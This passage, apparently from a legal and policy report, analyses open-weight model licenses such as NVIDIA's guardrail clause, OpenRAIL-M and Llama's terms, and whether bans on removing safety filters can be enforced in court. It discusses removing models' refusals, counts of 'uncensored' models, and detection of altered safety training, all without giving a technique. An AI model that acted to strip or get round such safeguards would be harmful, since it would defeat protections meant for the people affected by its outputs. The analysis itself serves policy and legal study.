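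The copyright trigger matters most to companies that own a lot of text or images. Suppose a newspaper uses an OpenMDW-1.1 model to sort its archive, then sues the developer, claiming that the weights contain copies of its articles. It would lose the right to use the model, whereas under Apache 2.0 it would keep its copyright license. Dolan defends the trigger by arguing that a licensee shouldn't rely on a license to materials while claiming in court that those materials are unlawful. One participant in *For Approval* objected that a writer cannot tell whether a model contains their work without using it, since the weights are only tables of numbers. Another replied that the termination term makes it harder to bring copyright suits like those now in the courts. The writer could test the model before suing, because the license ends only when the suit begins, but testing it after that would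 need some other legal basis.

In *For Approval*, the lawyer Pamela Chestek (2026) raised the separate problem that OpenMDW's terms would seem to apply to any other developer's code included in a release, such as a package under the permissive MIT license. A user who lost the OpenMDW license could probably still get the package from its original source, so this is more of an inconvenience than a serious risk.

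### Models under two licenses

A model built on another company's model can carry both companies' terms. NVIDIA made Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B by modifying Meta's Llama 3.3, and its model card listed the Open Model License as the governing terms and the Llama 3.3 license as "additional information". In *Contradictory licensing terms*, posted on the model's Hugging Face forum, the user JLouisBiz complained that the two licenses conflicted. The person who replied said that "users should comply with both licenses" and described this as a verbatim response from NVIDIA's legal team. NVIDIA was licensing only its own contribution and included Meta's license because Meta required it.

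JLouisBiz replied with a long analysis, apparently from a chatbot, which concluded that NVIDIA could not relicense Llama without Meta's permission. That is probably true, but NVIDIA had not claimed to relicense Llama. Meta's license lets people modify Llama and own their modifications. Users can also comply with both licenses at once, for example by displaying "Built with Llama" and including NVIDIA's notice. A company above Meta's size limit still needs Meta's permission, even though NVIDIA has no such limit.

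An exception in one license does not excuse a breach of the other. Suppose a company removes the model's refusals and puts an equally strict filter around it. Under NVIDIA's October 2025 text, it can argue that the filter is a substantially similar guardrail. But the Llama 3.3 policy also bans intentionally removing safety measures and has no exception for replacements, so Meta could still object. The company therefore has to meet Meta's stricter rule on replacements and NVIDIA's stricter rule on accidental weakening.

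### Open-source status

The Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition does not allow a license to restrict use by field of endeavor, such as business or genetic research. The OpenRAIL-M and Llama 4 licenses do not meet the definition because they list forbidden purposes.

The guardrail clause is a less obvious case, since it applies equally to hospitals, banks and hobbyists. It conflicts more directly with the definition's third criterion, which requires a license to allow modifications. The initiative's separate Open Source AI Definition includes the freedom to modify a system for any purpose, including to change its output. A user who may not weaken a model's refusals lacks that freedom. On 28 August, while OpenMDW-1.1 was still under review, Richard Fontana (2026), in *For Approval*, quoted a message in which McCoy Smith wrote that both tests apply to AI licenses.

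Many companies never read these definitions because they sort licenses with software. ScanCode labels the October 2025 license "Proprietary Free", which means roughly that the product costs nothing but has terms a company must follow. Llama 4's policy has the same label, while the first version of OpenMDW and NVIDIA's Nemotron license are labeled "Permissive". The labels are useful for a first pass but hide some differences. For example, a company that automatically approves everything labeled "Permissive" would miss that the Nemotron license requires users to indemnify NVIDIA, a duty that Apache 2.0 does not impose on ordinary users.

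### The European Union's exemption

The EU's AI Act places lighter duties on developers who release general-purpose models under a free and open-source license. The law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* explains that the exemption removes certain duties to write technical documentation and inform downstream companies. Developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

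To qualify, a license must allow access, use, modification and distribution. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission ruled out licenses that allow only research, forbid redistribution or impose limits based on the number of users. Llama 4's 700-million-user threshold is such a limit. However, the Commission accepts safety-based terms that restrict use in areas with a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and rest on objective, non-discriminatory criteria.

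A safety restriction therefore doesn't automatically disqualify a model from the exemption. Some of OpenRAIL-M's bans, such as the one on predicting crimes, seem to be the kind the Commission had in mind. The guardrail clause fits less well because it limits modification rather than use in a dangerous area, and the Act expressly requires a license to allow modification. NVIDIA's best argument would be that the replacement exception lets users change any safeguard as long as they keep a similar level of protection, but it could not argue this for the January 2025 text. The guidelines don't settle whether a license with this clause qualifies, so a developer who needs the exemption would be safer with Apache 2.0 or OpenMDW-1.1.

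### The dispute over use restrictions

Danish Contractor, Daniel McDuff and colleagues argued for licenses like OpenRAIL-M in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2022). They argued that researchers and companies have good reasons to share models, but many worry about misuse. Ethical guidelines can shape norms but are hard to enforce, whereas a license can make the same expectations legally binding. In a 2024 paper on standardizing such licenses, McDuff and colleagues counted roughly 40,000 software and model repositories that had adopted them by the end of 2023. They also warned that too many versions would confuse users and weaken the licenses' effect.

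The Open Source Initiative answers that giving everyone freedom includes giving it to people who will do harm. Open-source advocates also argue that every custom list of forbidden uses needs a legal review, and that people who intend to commit fraud are unlikely to read it. Dolan advertises OpenMDW-1.1 as having "no use restrictions".

The advocates' practical argument is stronger against the guardrail clause than against OpenRAIL-M. Few people have a good reason to defame someone, but many have a good reason to change a filter, as the robotics team in the earlier example did. The clause therefore burdens more harmless users for each harmful one it might deter. One argument for the clause is that removing a safeguard can make many kinds of misuse easier at once, including some that no list of forbidden purposes anticipates.

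### What each choice costs and buys

For a developer who mainly wants people to adopt a model, a permissive license is the simplest choice. Users can fine-tune the model without asking a lawyer whether its refusal rate matters, and they can combine it with other models more easily. OpenMDW-1.1 is still new, and Apache 2.0 is far more familiar to corporate lawyers. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), published on the license's own website, counted 48 groups of models from 12 groups of publishers under OpenMDW's two versions in August. A developer who chooses a permissive license gives up any contractual say over misuse and has to rely on the law and on safeguards that users are free to remove.

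OpenRAIL-M gives the developer grounds to object to particular uses, but it doesn't require users to keep a filter in place. A model released under it doesn't qualify as open source, and everyone who redistributes the model has paperwork to do. The license suits a developer with a specific worry, such as that a medical model isn't reliable enough for diagnosis.

A developer who wants to protect safeguards could improve on NVIDIA's wording by keeping its replacement exception, limiting the clause to intentional acts as Meta does, and giving users a period in which to fix a breach. An older software license, version 1.1 of the Mozilla Public License, had a similar period, giving users who brought a patent claim 60 days' notice and a chance to cure before they lost rights. The developer should also list the protected safeguards by name, so that users can tell before fine-tuning which changes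 would put their license at risk.

When choosing between two models of similar quality, users should give the license the most weight if they plan to change the model. A company that runs a model unaltered for internal summaries can usually accept any of these licenses except the Community Model License, whose subscription requirement may apply even then. Companies that plan to fine-tune the model, replace its filters or sell a derivative would benefit much more from Apache 2.0 or OpenMDW-1.1. Cooley also recommends a contingency plan for changes in license terms or availability. For a model with a guardrail clause, that could mean testing a permissively licensed substitute before the product depends on the original.

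## What it would take to enforce the clause

### Finding a breach

To enforce the guardrail clause, NVIDIA would first have to learn that someone had triggered it. The October 2025 license doesn't require users to report changes or let NVIDIA inspect their systems, so NVIDIA can see only what people publish or sell. A bank that switched off a filter for internal use could go unnoticed for years.

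10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models with deliberately removed safeguards that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 repackaged copies. Sokhansanj's 2025 count, which 10a Labs cites, covered 8,608 models. These totals include every developer's models, not only NVIDIA's. Many are easy to find because their names mention the change.

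If the publisher doesn't disclose the change, NVIDIA would have to test the model. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes a test that looks for altered safety training in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The evaluation covered 14 model configurations from four families. Nominally the same technique left different traces in two models, so a detector that finds one may miss the other. The test also requires the model's weights, so NVIDIA could run it on a published model but not on a product that a company runs on its own servers.

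With such a product, NVIDIA could only send requests and study the replies. Unblurred faces in a Cosmos video would be fairly good evidence of a bypass, but a harmful reply from a language model could have several causes, including accidental weakening during fine-tuning. The company behind the product might also have a replacement guardrail elsewhere in its system, and NVIDIA might not learn about it until a lawsuit forced the company to hand over documents. Companies that obey the license's notice rules are the easiest to identify, since their products carry the words "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos".

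### Condition or covenant

If NVIDIA found a breach, it would probably want to sue for copyright infringement, because that claim can reach people who never agreed to the license. In US law, breaking a license term can be infringement only if the term is a condition, meaning that the permission to copy depends on it. If the term is a covenant (a promise), the user still has permission, and the owner can sue only for breach of contract. Two appeals court rulings show how judges distinguish conditions from covenants.

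In the first case, Robert Jacobsen's group gave away a program for configuring the chips in model trains, under a license that required users to keep the authors' names and copyright notices and to describe any changes. A commercial competitor allegedly copied some of the files without doing so. The trial court treated the requirements as covenants and refused an injunction ordering the competitor to stop. In the appeals court's opinion in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, Hochberg (2008) rejected that view because the license granted rights "provided that" users met the requirements, and under California law those words usually create a condition. She added that a copyright holder can allow some modifications and prevent others, which is what NVIDIA attempts with the guardrail clause.

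The second ruling reached the opposite conclusion. MDY sold Glider, a program that automatically played the early levels of Blizzard's online game World of Warcraft, although Blizzard's terms banned such programs. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment*, Callahan (2010) held for the Ninth Circuit that the ban was a covenant, or promise, because nothing in Blizzard's terms made the license depend on obeying it. The court applied Delaware law, under which judges read ambiguous terms as promises where they can, since conditions can make people forfeit their rights.

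The court also held that a breach counts as infringement only if it involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or adapting the work, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions Versus Contract Covenants* (2011). Glider did not copy or alter the game's software. Callahan gave the example of a license to make one copy of a book without reading the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies would infringe the copyright, but making one copy and reading to the end would only breach the contract.

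The Blizzard case would be an important precedent for NVIDIA, whose license also chooses Delaware law and sends disputes to courts in Santa Clara County, California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. NVIDIA has a strong argument on the first requirement because section 2.2 of the October text makes the user's rights "explicitly conditioned on Your full compliance", a statement Blizzard's terms lacked. A user could object that "full compliance", read literally, would make even forgetting to include a notice an infringement. However, the guardrail clause has its own termination wording and does not depend on that general phrase.

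The second requirement depends on what the user did. Training the refusals out of a language model produces an altered copy of the weights, which would be an adaptation if copyright protects the weights. Turning off a filter in the settings is more like reading a book than copying or adapting it. NVIDIA could respond that the license ended when the user turned off the filter, so the user makes an unlicensed copy each time a computer loads the model into memory after that.

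The user could reasonably answer that US law lets the owner of a copy of a computer program load it into memory as an "essential step" in using it. Blizzard's players could not rely on this rule. They were licensees rather than owners, partly because Blizzard tightly restricted transfers of the game. NVIDIA lets users sell and give away its models, so they could more easily argue that they own their copies. A court would also have to accept that the model is a computer program.

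### Whether copyright protects the weights

NVIDIA can claim infringement only if it owns a copyright in what the user copied. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright probably doesn't protect model weights. US copyright requires a human author, and the Copyright Office compares prompting an AI system to instructing a commissioned artist. Training is similar in that developers choose the data and the method, but an automated process sets the billions of individual weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and the weights are arguably just a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

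The best counterargument is that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, even though people can't read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. They also doubt that a developer could claim the weights as a compilation of its training data, because developers collect most of that data automatically from other people's work and a model does not preserve it as a database does.

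They are more confident that copyright protects the software that comes with a model, because people wrote it. NVIDIA may well own a copyright in the Cosmos program that checks prompts or pixelates faces. A user who rewrites that program adapts a protected work, but one who deletes it and runs the video model with other software copies none of it. So even for Cosmos, copyright in the filter gives NVIDIA little help against the simplest way of removing it.

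None of this is settled. The essay *Shadow Derivatives*, in the online edition of the *Texas Law Review*, also places weights outside the usual categories, as "neither expressive works nor discrete inventions". Recent European rulings concern a different question, whether a model contains copies of the works it learned from. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) reports that a German court took the view in GEMA v. OpenAI that it can. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) recounts that England's High Court found in Getty Images v. Stability AI in 2025 that Stable Diffusion does not store its training data. If a model does contain copies, the rights belong to those works' authors, which wouldn't give NVIDIA a copyright in the weights.

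### What a contract claim could reach

If a copyright claim fails, NVIDIA still has a contract with anyone who accepted the license. Henderson and Lemley explain that US courts generally enforce terms when a user has clicked to agree, but rarely when the terms are only posted on a website. NVIDIA therefore has a stronger contract claim against someone who filled in the acceptance form on a Hugging Face page than against someone who got the files from a mirror site. Under the license, any use counts as acceptance, but a user who never had notice of the license could dispute that.

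The wording of the guardrail clause also makes a contract claim harder. Such a claim needs a broken promise, and the October text contains no promise to leave guardrails alone. It provides only that the user's rights end. That helps NVIDIA if copyright protects the model, because continued use then requires permission. Otherwise, the user has lost a permission that the law never required. NVIDIA could argue that the license implies a promise to stop using the model, but the license does not state one. The Community Model License is better drafted for this purpose because it contains an outright ban and a duty to destroy copies.

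Federal copyright law might also preempt the claim. It overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright claims under another name, even when the material has no copyright protection. Courts disagree about how far this applies to contracts. In 1996 the Seventh Circuit held that a private agreement is different enough from copyright to survive, but in 2022 the Second Circuit barred the lyrics website Genius from using its terms of service to stop Google from copying transcriptions. In 2024 Judge Alsup, of the federal trial court whose district includes Santa Clara County, rejected the social network X's attempt to use its terms against a company that collected public posts.

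Henderson and Lemley expect rules on responsible use to fare better than bans on competition. A ban on impersonating people, for example, protects privacy rather than control over copying. The guardrail clause is harder to defend this way because it restricts modification, and the right to adapt a work belongs to the copyright owner. NVIDIA could stress the clause's safety purpose, but the clause also covers digital rights management, which weakens that argument.

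Two other federal laws offer little help:

- **The Digital Millennium Copyright Act** prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. In the Ninth Circuit, a claim about a lock on access needs no link to infringement, as Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Says DMCA Anticircumvention Provision Gives New Access Prevention Right* (2011) explains, and Blizzard kept part of its victory over MDY on this ground. But anyone can open weights that NVIDIA has published. Henderson and Lemley report that in 2024 the Copyright Office took the position that bypassing a model's guardrails does not violate this law. NVIDIA would have a better case if someone broke the encryption on a locked model.
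- **The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act** is an anti-hacking law. Henderson and Lemley consider a user who removes the filter from a downloaded image generator, and conclude that this is misuse of something the user already has, not unauthorized access to a computer.

### People who never accepted the license

Suppose a developer trains the refusals out of an NVIDIA language model and posts the result under Apache 2.0. A clinic downloads it without seeing NVIDIA's license. Section 3.3 of the October text permits the Apache release only if the developer has complied with NVIDIA's license. If the developer's rights ended when the refusals were removed, the developer had no authority to license NVIDIA's part of the model under Apache.

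The clinic made no contract with NVIDIA, and contracts generally bind only the people who make them. Henderson and Lemley note that courts are also reluctant to enforce restrictions that follow a product from one owner to the next. Copyright is different because it is "a right against the world", a phrase Callahan quotes. If copyright protects the weights, NVIDIA could claim that the clinic is copying them without permission. The clinic could respond by accepting NVIDIA's license, which is open to anyone, and pointing out that it has not bypassed a guardrail itself.

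| | If copyright protects the weights | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, who accepted the license and removed the refusals | Infringement claim, and possibly a contract claim | Contract claim only, if a court finds a promise and no preemption |
| The clinic, which never saw the license | Infringement claim, with a fair defense | Probably no claim |

Many people are in a similar position to the clinic, because license terms often disappear as models spread. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared 320,065 pairs of models on Hugging Face, each consisting of a model and one derived from it. The licenses differed in about 15% of pairs, and the derived model's license was usually less restrictive. Google's Gemma license, for instance, most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT.

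More license terms disappear when a model goes into an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 35.5% of the steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with a permissive license. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study of popular models, found that only 4.2% of steps from a model to an application kept AI-specific licenses such as OpenRAIL and Llama's. Of the 321 applications that used the coding model StarCoder and declared a license, 314 had dropped StarCoder's terms.

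These audits compare license labels, so they can't show how many of the changes were breaches. Section 3.3, for example, allows some derivatives of NVIDIA's models to carry a different license. But the audits show that a person at the end of the chain often has no sign that a guardrail clause existed.

### Takedowns, injunctions and damages

The cheapest remedy is a takedown request, a notice asking a website to remove infringing files. Meta sent these in 2023 to unofficial sites hosting its first Llama model. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta gave up as copies spread and people began to contest the requests. A takedown request also depends on a copyright claim, so NVIDIA would face the same doubts as in court about whether copyright protects model weights.

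A hosting platform can remove a model under its own rules without deciding who owns the weights, but other copies stay online. One account that had published 936 repackaged models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data, but downstream copies of those models remained. Three accounts had produced 52% of all repackaged copies, so a platform would affect far more files by acting against the largest redistributors than by pursuing each original.

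An injunction would be the most useful remedy against an identifiable company. NVIDIA's license lets either side seek one in any jurisdiction, although disputes generally go to Santa Clara County. Hochberg wrote that terms like Jacobsen's might be meaningless without injunctions because the financial loss is hard to calculate. At the time, the Ninth Circuit presumed that copyright infringement caused harm that money could not repair, but she noted that one court had already questioned this. Without the presumption, NVIDIA would need evidence of such harm, such as damage to its reputation from abusive videos labeled "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos". An injunction could stop a company from selling a product but could not remove copies from other people's computers.

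NVIDIA would find damages hard to prove because it charges nothing for its open models and so loses no fee when someone misuses one. Blizzard, by contrast, could show that it spent $940,000 a year answering complaints about automated players, and it also claimed lost subscriptions. The license's indemnity may be more useful to NVIDIA in practice. If someone harmed by an unfiltered model sued NVIDIA, the company could ask the user who had accepted the license to cover the cost, without having to prove that anyone had bypassed a guardrail.

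As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had sued to enforce responsible-use terms, even where misuse was obvious. They had seen companies threaten to enforce their terms, and developers had suspended accounts on hosted services. One likely reason for this caution is that a lawsuit could backfire. Many developers train on material from websites whose terms forbid it, and those websites could later use a ruling that strengthened such terms against them. If a developer lost, users would learn that the restrictions could not be enforced.

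### The debate over license terms as a safety measure

Even an unenforceable term can change behavior. Cooley tells companies to treat the license as the first legal question when they consider an open-weight model. A company with assets may obey a doubtful term because even winning a lawsuit is expensive. Henderson and Lemley also cite research showing that people feel bound by contracts that courts would not enforce. A breach gives a hosting platform a simple reason to remove a model without judging how dangerous it is. A private license can also restrict harmful material, such as some hate speech, that the First Amendment prevents the US government from banning.

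Henderson and Lemley see some value in narrow terms of this kind but warn policymakers against relying on them. They argue that such terms may discourage honest research without stopping people who mean harm. Llama 3.2's ban on circumventing safety measures, for example, has no exception for good-faith research. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reports that its authors withheld their altered versions of one Gemma model because Google's policy forbids circumventing safety filters, although others had already posted similar models.

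That case supports the critics, since the restriction held back the researchers without reducing the public supply. The thousands of altered models on Hugging Face also support them, although counting published models can't show how many companies decided against removing a safeguard. License terms probably deter companies most when someone will check the license, such as a large customer or a buyer of the company. Their effect also depends on the developer's willingness to enforce them, and a developer has more commercial reason to pursue a competitor than a stranger who misuses a free model.

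### Alternatives

Developers could make safeguards harder to remove. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) recommends filtering sexual material out of training data and using training methods that resist later tampering. It links such filtering to less sexual use of Stable Diffusion models. These measures work on anonymous users as well as companies, but they only make misuse harder. Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that no method could reliably prevent harmful changes to open weights.

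Testing before release could show how much protection remains after an attack. Ordinary safety tests send requests to the model as released, so they miss what people can do once they have the weights. *Video Deepfake Abuse* therefore supports testing open models after deliberately harmful fine-tuning, and notes that few developers have done this. Governments may not address this soon. Cooley cites reports that the White House's voluntary guidelines for reviewing advanced models do not apply to open-weight ones.

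With staged access, a developer gives the model to a small group first and widens access as it learns about the risks. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration discussed this option in 2024. A developer that hosts the model during the early stages can cut off a user who misuses it, which is far simpler than suing. But outside researchers and small companies may have to wait, and the developer loses this control once it publishes the weights.

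Henderson and Lemley prefer laws against harmful uses because legislators, unlike companies' lawyers, are publicly accountable. Some of these uses, such as making sexual images of children, are already crimes. Laws that work through licenses have the same weakness as the licenses. For example, California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to make their licensees preserve watermarking, which embeds hidden marks that identify AI-generated content. If courts will not enforce that license term, users have little incentive to comply. A law that applied directly to the person making an abusive image would avoid disputes over copyright and acceptance of the license, though the authorities would still have to identify that person.
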